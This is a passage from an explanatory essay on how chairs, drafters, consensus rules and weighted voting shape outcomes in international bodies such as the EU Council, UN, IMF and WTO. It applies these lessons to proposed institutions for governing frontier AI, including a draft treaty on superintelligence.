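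A member also cannot set an agenda for states that refuse to attend. *International Negotiations and Agenda Setting*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes four experiments by Nour Kteily and colleagues in which people in a powerful position were more willing to negotiate when the weaker side proposed starting with minor issues. People in a weak position preferred to start with the most important issues and tended to see an agenda that began with minor ones as stalling. The experiments measured willingness to begin talks, not who did better in them. Still, a small country that wants the main AI powers to discuss binding limits might have to put a minor issue first on the agenda.

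Finally, states can take the matter to another forum. If the three strictest of the five states agreed on a rule among themselves, they would no longer have to accept 6 to get the mildest state's consent, and a gatekeeper in the original body could not stop them. Whether this is worth doing depends on which states leave. A strict testing rule would achieve little if all the large AI developers were in the two states that stayed.

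## How much influence do chairs and drafters have in practice?

The models of agenda control assume that the chair knows what every member will accept. In a real negotiation she may come close, because governments tell her things in private that they hide from one another. Tallberg (2006) bases the theory of chairing in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* on the good reasons governments have for confiding in the chair.

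He describes three ways talks can fail without a chair. Delegates may raise so many questions that they never settle any. They may miss a deal that would suit everyone because each side hides how far it would go. Or they may need to bargain with an outside body and have nobody to speak for them. Governments therefore let a chair control the agenda, hear in confidence what each side would accept, and represent them, although she can use the same powers to get what her own country wants.

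### What the chair hears in private

Suppose five states want a testing rule of strictness 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 respectively. They decide by consensus, and if they fail there will be no rule. The state that wants 5 would accept anything up to 10 but says its limit is 7. The state that wants 13 prefers any rule to none but insists on at least 9. If everyone believes them, the talks fail, even though all five would have accepted 8.

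A chair can discover this by meeting each delegation alone, in what EU diplomats call "confessionals". She might then propose 8 and save the talks. She might also propose 9.5 and tell the mildest state that the strictest won't take less, and nobody else could show that she was wrong. Tallberg expects chairs both to make agreement more likely and to pick the version they like best.

Chairs can also call on the secretariat's specialists, so they often understand the subject and the rules of procedure better than most delegates. Chairs decide how often delegates meet, whether delegates meet all together or in small groups, and whether they work from rival proposals or a single text.

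The decision rule limits how much a chair can shape the outcome. Tallberg expects chairs to have less influence under consensus than under majority rule. Similarly, if one of five states makes the only proposal, it can get less from the other four when it needs everyone's consent than when it needs only a majority.

How states choose the chair also matters. If the job rotates, Tallberg expects members to tolerate some self-interest, since each will have its turn. If states elect a chair, they can choose someone from a country with moderate views or little at stake, limit the term, or appoint two co-chairs who watch each other. An international official in the chair has no country to favour but may favour the organisation's own goals. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI has one of these safeguards, two co-chairs. The AI summits change hosts each time, but no government can count on a turn, so participants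 have less reason to tolerate a host's self-interest.

Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs try to be neutral because they think a chair should be, and have influence because delegates trust them. The two theories are hard to tell apart by watching a chair at work. A self-interested chair would also want to look fair, because delegates who distrusted her would stop confiding in her.

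### Six turns in the EU chair

EU countries take six-month turns chairing most meetings of the Council, where their governments negotiate laws. A former head of the Council's legal service called this presidency a responsibility without power. Tallberg disagrees in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, based on six cases from 1999 to 2002.

In early 1999 Germany chaired the Council of the EU while a law on recycling old cars was awaiting formal adoption. Governments had informally agreed on the law under the previous presidency. Germany went back on the agreement, delayed the adoption until the end of its term and used the time to gather enough allies to block the law. Later that year Finland used the chair to promote a policy it favoured, on the EU's northern neighbours. It wrote the policy into its work programme, put it on the agendas of several groups of ministers and organised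 a conference about it.

Two other cases concern the terms of a deal. Under the German presidency, governments unanimously agreed on a farm policy reform that closely followed Germany's position paper. When France chaired the negotiation of the Treaty of Nice in 2000, it presented its own positions as compromise proposals and used its control of the text to keep alternatives out. In the last two cases, Sweden's handling of EU transparency rules and Denmark's handling of the talks on admitting new members, the presidency had to represent the other governments.

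Tallberg chose presidencies with views at one end of the range because when a moderate country chairs a negotiation that ends in a moderate deal, nobody can tell whether the chair affected the outcome. He also argues that an extreme chair is the least likely to succeed, so its successes are stronger evidence of influence. For each case, he asked whether the result would have been the same with a different country in the chair. That is the right question, but the answer depends on his reading of documents and interviews, because nobody can rerun the Nice summit under another country's presidency.

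In a review of this research, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, Häge (2019) points out that case studies of the presidency's influence on the terms of deals often involve the largest member states, whose influence might have come from their size instead. He finds much stronger evidence for the presidency's power over the schedule. The share of meeting time given to most policy areas changed from one presidency to the next, and these changes account for 10–35% of the variation over time. Some of that may be coincidence, since other events can also start and stop within a six-month presidency, and the calculation doesn't directly measure what each government wanted to prioritise.

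The Council's handbook accepts that a presidency will have political priorities for its six months, but says that the presidency must not favour its own position on the substance. Other governments seem to enforce that limit. Häge describes a German presidency that tried to change the text of a pollution law at the last minute and met fierce resistance, although parts of the change survived. But when Britain took over the presidency in 1992, it let negotiations stall on a working-time law it disliked. A six-month delay does little harm to the other members, so they may not think it worth fighting.

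Chairs may even give way more than other members. As EU chair in 2007, Germany dropped its fairly accommodating position on Russia to build a common EU stance that more critical eastern members could support. *The Presidency Effect* (Allerkamp, 2015) notes growing evidence that countries vote no less often during their presidency, and that some change their positions even before it starts.

### Counting the chair's wins

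Case studies can't show whether presidencies usually get more of what they want than other members do. To test this, *The Council Presidency* (Warntjen 2008) used a dataset in which experts had placed each EU government's position and the final decision on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysis covered 1,381 observations, each one country's position on one of 94 disputed issues.

To decide whether a country had done unusually well, he needed a prediction of what the Council would have decided anyway. He used two. One assumes that governments compromise, so the result is an average of their positions in which countries with more voting power, and those that care more about the issue, count for more:

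predicted result = Σ (voting power × importance × position) / Σ (voting power × importance).

If the five states had equal power and cared equally about the issue, the prediction would be 8.4. A final rule of 9 would then count as a win for the two strictest states and a loss for the other three.

The other prediction assumes hard bargaining. The least eager member whose vote is still necessary gets its preferred rule, because the more eager members would rather accept its terms than keep the existing rule. If the existing rule were 4 and four of the five states had to agree, the predicted outcome would be 6, the rule preferred by the fourth most eager state.

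Warntjen then estimated how often a country beats each prediction, with and without the support of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws.

| Prediction | Commission support | Chance of a win if not in the chair | Chance of a win if in the chair at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
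| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Chairing the final stage helps a country about as much as having the Commission's support, or somewhat less, depending on the prediction. Chairing at any other stage doesn't consistently help, whether the Commission has just introduced the proposal, governments are reaching a first political agreement or the proposal is pending. *The Council Presidency in the European Union* (Thomson, 2008) also found that results were more favourable to the country in the chair at adoption, though Warntjen reports that this was significant only at the 10% level.

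The percentages count wins but don't measure their size. Warntjen had a good reason for this, since equal distances on the scale can differ in importance. On one education law, the 100-point scale ran from no money to €2.5 billion for one issue, and from the phrase "European Dimension of Education" to "European Education Area" for another. A country that won the argument about the phrase didn't win as much as one that got the money.

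A more serious problem is that the presidency helps to decide when the final stage takes place. Suppose two countries hold consecutive presidencies. The first dislikes the text on the table and waits, while the second likes it and brings it to a decision in its first month. The record then shows that the second country got what it wanted while in the chair, although neither country changed the text. Häge raises this objection to all the studies that use these data, and it would explain why only the final stage matters. In this example, the chair did give the second country some power, but over the date of the decision rather than its content.

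Budgets are a better test of a chair's influence because a chair can't easily postpone them to a more favorable time. Häge cites research showing that countries receive a larger share of EU spending when they hold the presidency during budget negotiations, and that they use their term to direct more development aid to their former colonies. Since the order of presidencies doesn't depend on who needs money that year, these results are hard to explain unless the presidency gives countries some influence over the terms. Häge finds it puzzling that other governments allow this, since they can all see where the money goes.

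### Chairs at the United Nations

An EU presidency works with a couple of dozen governments that meet constantly, while a UN chair may face nearly 200, many of which she hardly knows. Blavoukos and Bourantonis (2010), in *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations*, compare four UN cases and group the factors that affect a chair's influence into the chair's mandate, the resources available and the formal constraints, especially the decision rule.

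In January 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia wanted the Soviet Union's permanent seat on the Security Council. Britain, which held the Council presidency, called a meeting of heads of state and government, who may sit on the Council without submitting credentials for approval. Boris Yeltsin took the Soviet seat, and members never had a formal occasion to ask whether he was entitled to it. Britain may only have made easier a result that was coming anyway. Japan and India, which both wanted a reformed Council, accepted that Russia should have the seat.

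A chair can only find a deal if there is one that enough members would accept. As president of the UN General Assembly in 1996–97, Razali Ismail of Malaysia chaired the working group on enlarging the Security Council and met 165 of the UN's 185 members to find out what they wanted. He probably knew more about governments' positions than anyone else. In March 1997 he proposed a plan with new permanent seats. Pakistan, Argentina and Mexico were among its fiercest opponents because their regional rivals, India and Brazil, might get the seats. The Assembly never adopted the plan.

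In the Geneva disarmament committee of the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were permanent co-chairs and set the agenda together. Non-aligned members complained that this made the committee slow to take up the General Assembly's requests. The two co-chairs had a common interest in keeping other countries' questions off the agenda, though they surely checked each other on many things, as Tallberg suggests co-chairs will. As the two superpowers, they might have kept those questions off the agenda even without being chairs. An AI body co-chaired by the two leading AI powers could have the same problem.

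In the fourth case, the UN conference that wrote the Law of the Sea treaty, a chair went too far with a text.

### The single negotiating text

When 150 delegations each bring their own wording, the proposals are hard to compare. Chairs often deal with this by asking everyone to work from one document, called a single negotiating text. The chair may write it, or ask the secretariat or a trusted delegate to do so. At the Law of the Sea conference in 1975, the chairs of the three main committees each wrote one part of the conference's negotiating text.

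Delegates can usually change anything in such a text, but the drafter's wording determines which changes they have to ask for. In the invented Geneva meeting, State B's draft told developers to test their models "where appropriate". A delegation that disliked this wording had to notice it, raise the matter, give reasons and find allies. If State B had left the words out and asked for them later, it would have had to do that work itself. In a fifty-page text, a small delegation won't have time to raise all its objections. Knapp's finding that Security Council resolutions tend to reflect their drafters' preferences fits this account.

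Negotiators put square brackets around words they haven't agreed on. A delegation that wants to delete "where appropriate" asks for brackets around it, and the phrase stays unsettled until delegations agree to remove either the brackets or the words. If the text must pass by consensus, brackets take away much of the drafter's advantage, because the bracketed words need everyone's consent to stay. The drafter keeps that advantage mostly in passages that nobody brackets. A chair can also issue a new version with some of the brackets removed, which again leaves it to any delegation that disagrees to object.

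The first number proposed may also influence the final one. Experiments in which two people haggle over a price have repeatedly found that the first offer pulls the final price towards it. The researchers control who makes that offer and how high it is, so bargaining power doesn't explain the effect. But the people in these experiments usually bargain alone, once, over one number, and with only a vague idea of what the thing is worth. A ministry that has studied a draft treaty for six weeks should be harder to sway. Even so, few governments have a firm figure of their own for how long an AI system should be tested, so a draft that says "sixty days" may still influence what they agree to.

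A first draft also has less influence if others can make counterproposals. Häge argues that an EU presidency gains little from writing the first draft when any member may propose amendments, unless the presidency knows something about the possible deals that the others don't.

Members can also restrict chairs' drafting powers if a chair goes too far. In 1977 Jens Evensen of Norway worked out a compromise on deep-sea mining at the Law of the Sea conference. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee responsible, then replaced it with a version closer to what developing countries wanted, which infuriated the United States. The conference responded the next year by barring all chairs from revising the text on their own initiative and requiring widespread and substantial support before any change.

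### Copenhagen and Cancún

Two UN climate summits a year apart come closer than most cases to showing what a change of chair can do. Denmark chaired the Copenhagen talks in December 2009, which broke down. The conference only "took note" of an accord that a small group of leaders had written in the final hours. Mexico chaired the next summit, in Cancún in 2010, which adopted agreements with much of the same content.

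*The 'power of process'* (2016) argues that countries' power and interests stayed largely constant between the Copenhagen and Cancún climate summits, and that the way the hosts and the UN managed the talks explains much of the difference in outcome. The evidence comes from direct observation and 55 interviews with senior negotiators, UN officials and organisers. Early in the Copenhagen summit, a newspaper published a draft that the Danish hosts had shown to only some countries, and many of the others felt the hosts were working behind their backs. Mexico, which hosted the Cancún summit, consulted widely and repeatedly assured delegates that it had no secret text.

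Other things also changed between Copenhagen and Cancún. The accord already existed, so the main emitters had made many of their concessions. Governments expected less, and ministers did most of the work that heads of government had attempted in Copenhagen. Failing to agree was also riskier, because a second failure in a row might have ended the UN talks. Any of these changes could have made agreement easier under a Danish chair as well. The people interviewed also knew how each summit had ended, so they may have remembered the successful hosts as skilful and the unsuccessful ones as clumsy.

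At the end of the Copenhagen talks, the chair also faced objections to the accord from several states. In Cancún only Bolivia still objected, and the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, declared the agreements adopted anyway. Cancún therefore succeeded partly because she decided that one state's objection did not prevent agreement. The comparison is reasonable evidence that good management raises the chance of a deal, but it offers little evidence about whether Mexico got better terms for itself.

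### Announcing what the meeting decided

The IMF routinely leaves this kind of judgement to its chair. The managing director, who chairs the Executive Board, normally establishes the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote. To do this, the managing director works out which position would win in a vote, then summarises the discussion in writing.

In the summary, "some", "many" and "most" each stand for a certain range in the number of directors who held a view. This limits how far the chair can exaggerate support, because a director who has kept count can object to a "many" that should have been a "some". But the terms reflect the number of directors, whereas formal decisions depend on votes, and rich countries have more votes. A view held by "most" directors could therefore still lose. The chair also chooses which views to mention first and which to call a conclusion.

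In the meetings Clegg studied, the managing director's summaries endorsed the lending countries' proposals. He may have been taking sides, or he may have been correctly reporting who had the votes. A co-chair of an AI meeting who writes that "many delegations" favoured outside testing has more freedom than the managing director did, unless the members have agreed on what "many" means.

No US Federal Reserve chair in López-Moctezuma's data lost a vote, and the committee's decisions follow the chair's proposals one for one.

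The chair's record of winning votes doesn't show that he gets the interest rate he wants, because he speaks to members before the meeting and hears all of them before he drafts his proposal. Suppose he would like a rate of 5% but expects members to reject anything above 4.75%. He proposes 4.75% and wins easily. A chair with no influence, who only ever proposed what the majority already wanted, would have the same perfect record. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know what rate the chair preferred before he considered how members would vote.

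## How do consensus, voting rules and membership change who has influence?

A body that decides by consensus has no record of votes to study, unlike the Federal Reserve. Because silence counts as consent, the minutes don't show whether members liked a text or thought the consequences of objecting would be too serious.

Some see consensus as protecting weak states, because even the smallest member can block a text that the largest wants. Others see it as hiding the power of strong states, because small members rarely dare to object, and if they do, strong members can take the issue to another forum.

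### When a veto stops working

Suppose a new trade agreement would leave a small country 10 units worse off than the old one. Under consensus, it can object and keep the old agreement. Then the two largest markets announce that they are leaving the old agreement and that any country that stays out of the new one will lose guaranteed access to them. Losing that access would leave the small country 30 units worse off, so it signs. It could have objected at any time, but objecting only helped while it could fall back on the old agreement.

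Richard Steinberg argues in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that powerful states have used access to their markets to conclude world trade talks on their terms. When the Uruguay Round closed in 1994, the United States and the European Community left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO package included rules on patents and services that many developing countries had resisted. Countries that refused it would have lost their guarantees of access to the two biggest markets.

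At the start of the same round, however, a group of developing countries and middle powers withheld consensus on opening the talks, and the United States, the European Community and Japan agreed to add subjects that the group wanted. Steinberg argues that small states have real bargaining power when a round opens, but that the binding rules come when it closes, and by then the strong states can threaten to leave. He also thinks strong states tolerate the earlier objections because those objections show what others will accept.

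His account doesn't prove that small countries would have done better under another rule. Joining the WTO also gave them things they wanted, such as a stronger system for settling disputes, so not everyone signed under pressure.

A state can lose out by objecting even if nobody threatens to leave, because a rich state can offer it aid, a loan or support on another issue in return for silence. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that such deals are easier under consensus because no government has to go on record as having changed its vote. She treats a consensus that forms despite a deep split between blocs as a credible sign of vote trading, but the drafters may instead have weakened the text until neither bloc objected to it.

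A state's influence also depends on attendance. At the WTO, only members present at the meeting can block consensus, so the consensus rule does little to protect a government that can't afford to send someone.

### Why keep a voting rule that nobody uses?

The WTO's formal rules give each member one vote and require a simple majority, but members almost never vote. Lockwood Payton found 102 organisations founded since the Second World War whose charters allow some form of non-unanimous vote. Eighteen of them, including the IMF, the World Bank and the International Tea Promotion Association, also have written provisions for consensus. Nearly all of these eighteen are supposed to try for consensus first and vote only if that fails.

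Her explanation starts from what states would choose. Strong states would most like votes weighted in their favour, and like one vote per state much less because developing countries could outvote them. Developing countries prefer one vote per state and least want weighted votes. Both sides rank consensus between the two, so each can accept it as a compromise.

If this is right, consensus helps the members who would lose a vote. At the IMF, where rich countries have most of the votes, consensus gives poorer members a say they would otherwise lack, though perhaps not a large one. In the UN General Assembly, developing countries have the majority, so consensus helps the strong states that would lose. If the Assembly discussed limits on frontier AI, requiring consensus would protect the United States and China from being outvoted by countries with no large AI developers.

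The UN's Law of the Sea conference shows how strong states can obtain a consensus rule even when outnumbered. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, made up well over two-thirds of the conference and wanted to decide by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Western European countries refused to negotiate on that basis. Only a few countries could mine the deep seabed, and a treaty without them would have achieved little, so the Group of 77 gave way. The conference agreed not to vote on a matter of substance until a two-thirds majority decided that all efforts at consensus had failed.

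When the conference finally voted on the treaty in 1982, the United States voted against it and stayed out. Its threat to leave had been real, which supports the view that consensus can conceal power. But the other countries went ahead anyway, so staying out doesn't always stop the others.

Lockwood Payton's data support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than the case. A major power was among the founders of 78% of the organisations with written consensus rules, compared with 59% of those without. With only eighteen organisations in the first group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Her list also leaves out bodies that came to decide by consensus without a written rule, as the General Assembly did.

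### What a small state gains from a seat

At the IMF, poorer members can't win a vote on their own, but they may get concessions in return for not objecting. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, argues that the United States and its allies value unanimity because open splits damage the IMF's reputation. A small state with a seat on the board could break that unanimity or tell others what happened in the meeting. It therefore gets concessions on its own loan, which it cares about most, and lets the powerful states control the rest.

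Countries with seats may differ from countries without them in all sorts of ways, which makes this hard to test. Luongo gets around much of the problem by looking at two groups of African countries, each of which shares one seat and passes it around all its members. The order is set far in advance, so a country can't easily get the seat because it is powerful or expects a crisis. (The rotation isn't perfect. Countries with faster growth and weaker administrations were somewhat more likely to get a turn.)

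Between 1980 and 2019, countries had about four more IMF loan conditions a year when one of their nationals was on the board. Luongo interprets this as a sign that some governments want conditions, because they can carry out a reform they favour and blame the IMF for it. He finds clear increases in labour conditions, such as wage limits and pension reforms, which can weaken the unions that might organise protests. Conditions on poverty, the environment and corruption, which can make a loan more popular, also clearly increased. Conditions on privatisation, trade, investment and debt, which the United States tends to favour, showed no statistically significant increase.

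The last comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the estimated increase in the conditions that the United States favours was about as large as the increase in labour conditions, though less precise. The data therefore don't rule out that powerful states simply imposed more conditions of several kinds. And if a government does use the IMF to weaken its unions, that benefits the government, but not necessarily the country.

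The evidence that a seat brings access is easier to interpret. At least one board member took part in 10 of the 19 loan negotiations where the borrower had a national on the board, compared with 34 of the 196 where it didn't. The records don't show which board member took part, but it was most likely the borrower's own national.

The effect on conditions was about the same whether the country held the main seat or only the deputy's. This suggests that being present mattered more than casting the votes. There were few votes to cast anyway, and in 2024 the two African groups had about 3.0% and 1.6% of the total vote.

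### Forty-nine votes can be worth as much as one

Even when members vote, a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51. B is decisive only in the coalition of A and B, and C only in the coalition of A and C, so by this measure B and C have equal power.

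| Who votes yes | Votes | Result | Who is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | Passes | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | Passes | A and C |
| B and C | 50 | Fails | Nobody |
| A, B and C | 100 | Passes | A |

A is decisive three times, and B and C once each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each of them can only win by joining A. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, expresses this as a share:

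power = times the member is decisive / times all members are decisive.

A's share is 3/5, and B and C have 1/5 each.

The number of votes needed matters as much as how many each member has. If a proposal needed 52 votes instead of 51, A and C could no longer win together. A and B would each be decisive twice, and C would never be decisive. Raising the threshold by one vote would remove all the voting power of a small state like C, which has only one vote.

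The IMF, for example, requires 85% of the votes for major changes to the institution. The United States, its largest shareholder, has about 17%, so it can block such changes alone.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is a poor assumption about real states. If A and B are rivals who never vote together, nothing can pass without C, and A may have to make large concessions to win its support. If A and B always agree, C is irrelevant. In an AI body dominated by the United States and China, a small third member could shift between being essential and being irrelevant after a single summit, even if the rules stayed the same.

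### Requiring two majorities

A double majority rule, which requires a proposal to pass two counts, can limit a body's largest members without giving every member a veto. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member governments, representing 65% of the population. In a formal vote, the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, requires the support of 60% of its members and of donors providing 60% of its contributions.

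Suppose five states have 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 votes. If each votes yes or no, there are 32 possible combinations. For each of four voting rules, the table shows how many combinations would pass a proposal and how much power each state has on the Banzhaf index.

| What a proposal needs | Combinations that pass it | State with 40 votes | State with 30 votes | Each state with 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
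| 51 votes | 13 | 44% | 20% | 12% |
| 51 votes and three states | 12 | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| Any three states | 16 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All five states | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Adding a requirement that at least three states agree removes only one winning combination, the two largest states acting alone. But it gives each state with 10 votes as much power as the state with 30.

Unanimity also makes the five states equal, but so does letting any three of them decide, and under unanimity nothing passes unless all five agree. That suits a state that is happy with the fallback. A small state that wants a new rule, perhaps because it can't test AI models itself, may be better off under a double majority, where it can be outvoted but doesn't need every other state's support to pass the rule.

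The two largest states might refuse to join under such a rule, as the strong states threatened to do at the Law of the Sea conference. The index measures power among members who have already agreed to take part.

### More members, less time

If each state speaks for five minutes, one round of speeches takes 50 minutes with ten states and 16 hours, or almost three six-hour days, with 193, before anyone has replied.

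Large organisations might therefore be expected to restrict debate. Panke, Hohlstein and Polat (2019), in *The constitutions of international organisations*, checked this by coding the treaties and rules of procedure of 114 organisations. They asked 34 questions, such as whether the chair may cut speeches short, whether the rules limit how many times a state may speak and whether a proposal needs a second state's support. The rules tended to leave more room for debate in smaller organisations, regional organisations and those that deal with security or economic policy.

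Size leaves much of the difference between bodies unexplained. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more room for debate, the fifteen-member UN Security Council scored 0.56 and the WTO, with more than ten times as many members, scored 0.52. Panke and colleagues also measured written rules rather than what delegates do, so the scores don't show whether a chair who has the power to cut off a president's speech ever does so.

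Strict time limits don't necessarily make states more equal. If every delegation gets five minutes to speak, delegates will probably do more of the bargaining in side meetings, which favours states with enough staff to attend them.

States can also save time by letting one member speak for a group, but this changes who has influence. Suppose nine states form three groups of three, and each group supports whatever most of its members want. Four states want outside testing of AI models, two in the first group and two in the second. Two of the three spokespersons will then ask for outside testing, although five of the nine states oppose it. If the groups need internal consensus instead, one reluctant member can keep its group from taking a position.

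Spokespersons may also put their own country first. On the IMF board, one director can represent as many as 23 countries. Luongo found that African directors spoke nearly twice as long when the board discussed their home country as when it discussed another country they represented. Edwin Mtei, a Tanzanian who served on the board, wrote in his memoir that he could devote himself to his wider role only after Tanzania's loan was agreed.

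A large membership also slows agreement. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the extra members can't account for all of the delay.

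Under consensus, the effect of adding members depends mostly on who they are. With no existing rule, the strictest of the five states negotiating a testing rule can get a strictness of at most 10. If a sixth state that wants 2 joins, the limit falls to 4, because the newcomer would rather have no rule than anything stricter. Under majority rule, the same newcomer would lower the strictest state's best result only from 13 to 12. Consensus therefore gives a body a strong reason to be careful about whom it admits, and gives states that dislike strict rules a strong reason to join.

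Cihon and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between wide participation and demanding rules. In their view, negotiators considerably weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the country later left.

### Who could block a rule on AI?

The most detailed voting rules in the AI proposals considered here come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft treaty for doing so. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work.

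*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible institutions: a scientific commission, an organisation that sets safety standards, a partnership that shares AI technology and a joint safety research project. It focuses on what each would do and who might belong to it, rather than on how members would vote. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons in existing security agreements, including those on chemical weapons and exports of military technology.

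The table compares particular decisions, since a single body can have different rules for different questions.

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who can block it | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a limit in the superintelligence draft | The Director-General | The United States or China | The old limit stays |
| Starting a large training run under the same draft | The country where it would take place | American or Chinese inspectors | The run doesn't start |
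| Approving a line in a scientific commission's summary, if it copied the climate panel | Scientists | Any government | The line stays out |
| Short-notice inspection for chemical weapons | Any member state | Three-quarters of a 41-member council | The inspection goes ahead |
| Updating the export list of the Wassenaar Arrangement | Member states and their expert groups | Any member | The old list stays |

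Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Both Council members must agree to change these thresholds, so whoever negotiates the original ones will influence the rules for a long time.

An unchanged limit on training operations gradually permits more capable models as training methods improve. A Council member that wanted looser rules could therefore get them by refusing to lower the limit. The draft slows this by restricting research and limiting larger runs to approved methods, but each newly approved method could still loosen the limit in practice.

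The Director-General can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto that approval. This gives the Director-General power over limits for a month, and perhaps longer if a Council member is embarrassed to cancel a safety measure already in force. But the Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, who might hesitate to annoy either government.

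For training runs, the default is the opposite. Inspectors from both the United States and China must give written approval for runs anywhere in the coalition, so either country can stop a run by doing nothing. A developer in India or France would need permission from Washington and Beijing, but the Indian and French governments would have no such power over American or Chinese developers.

Other states could attend the Council's discussions only by invitation and without a vote. They could refuse to join the agreement, but they would then lose access to AI chips. Their position would be much like that of the small country in the trade example, except that they would have no veto. The United States or China, by contrast, could wreck the agreement by leaving. Scher and colleagues accept this inequality because they think no agreement can work without both countries, and because fewer vetoes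 make it easier to change the rules. They leave open which other states might later join the Council. Under the consensus rule, each new member would add another veto.

### When doing nothing lets the inspection go ahead

If one state suspects another of making chemical weapons, it can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for an inspection at short notice. The organisation's Executive Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. The Council therefore cannot stop the inspection if any eleven members decline to vote against it. If the Council instead needed a three-quarters majority to approve an inspection, any eleven members could block it.

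Scher and colleagues model their short-notice inspections on these, but their draft requires its Executive Council to approve them. If approval needs consensus, as the Council's other active decisions do, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. Each could still watch the other with satellites and other intelligence, which the draft relies on heavily.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian technology with military uses, makes all its decisions by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia has used this to obstruct updates to the control lists since it invaded Ukraine. The other members have no procedure for expelling Russia, so some have introduced controls outside the arrangement.

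Both views of consensus partly fit this case. Russia could block changes to the joint list, but countries with advanced technology could still restrict their own exports. A member without such technology would not have had that alternative.

Removing vetoes from one body may not stop states from blocking action in another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but tougher measures depended on the UN Security Council, where Russia vetoed action. An AI inspectorate that could only report violations to the Security Council would face the same problem, since the United States and China both have vetoes there.

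### Small clubs and weighted seats

Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading AI states might need to deal with urgent risks first, because broad membership slows standard-setting. They warn that such a club may find it harder to recruit other countries later. It could offer them access to AI technology, or its members could restrict AI imports from countries that don't meet its standards. Newcomers would then adopt rules they had no part in writing, partly to gain that access or avoid those restrictions.

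A body can also admit many states but give the leading ones more power. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and members elect the other 22, aiming for regional balance. Wasil and colleagues think a broad AI agreement could similarly give leading AI states permanent seats or extra votes.

Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that built a worldwide satellite network, is a possible model for a joint AI project with explicit voting weights. Lockwood Payton lists it among organisations that combine weighted votes with a written provision for consensus. Under the agreement that took effect in 1973, a member's votes depended on how much it used the satellites, up to 40% of the total. The board tried to agree unanimously. If it couldn't, a proposal could pass with two-thirds of the votes from at least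 four members, or with the support of all but three members, however many votes they held.

The last option mattered a lot to the biggest member. With 40% of the votes, it could keep any proposal below two-thirds, but the other board members could still go ahead if they all disagreed with it. It needed three allies on the board to be sure of blocking them.

An AI project could copy this rule, but it would have to decide what votes should depend on. If they depended on spending on computing power, the United States would probably reach any limit immediately. If they depended on use of the project's models, as Intelsat's depended on use of its satellites, a populous country with no AI developers of its own could get a large share. Governments would know roughly how each formula would treat them, so negotiating the formula could be as hard as any later vote.

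## What does secrecy do to deliberation?

Officials at the US Federal Reserve learned in 1993 that the public would one day read what they said in meetings. They then disagreed with their chair less, asked fewer questions and quoted more figures. Researchers still dispute whether this improved their advice. AI bodies may have to settle the same question about their own discussions, which is harder because some of their evidence may be too dangerous to publish.

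### Four things a body can keep secret

In closed deliberation, a body keeps its discussion from outsiders, at least for a time. It can exclude them from the meeting, withhold the record, or not disclose which member took which position. It can also withhold the technical evidence that members relied on.

A body can be open in one of these ways and closed in another. UN Security Council members speak in public about resolutions they negotiated in private. The Bank of England's rate-setters debate freely on the first day of their meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay, but not of the first.

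How much outsiders learn about members' positions also depends on which record they see. Federal Reserve officials disagree much more in discussion than in their formal votes, so anyone who sees only the votes misses most of the disagreement.

### Reasons to close the door, and reasons not to

A delegate may avoid a sensible concession in public because it would look like a betrayal. David Stasavage modelled representatives who want their public to believe that they share its interests. According to *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), he found that such representatives may posture in an open meeting by proposing whatever their public already favours.

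Suppose voters in State C want AI developers to test new models for sixty days. They think there is an 80% chance that their delegate is loyal and a 20% chance that he secretly works for the AI companies. A disloyal delegate always asks for thirty days. A loyal one asks for sixty unless he learns that thirty would be enough, which happens a quarter of the time. If he then honestly asks for thirty, the chance that he is loyal, as far as his voters can tell, is

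(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2) = 50%.

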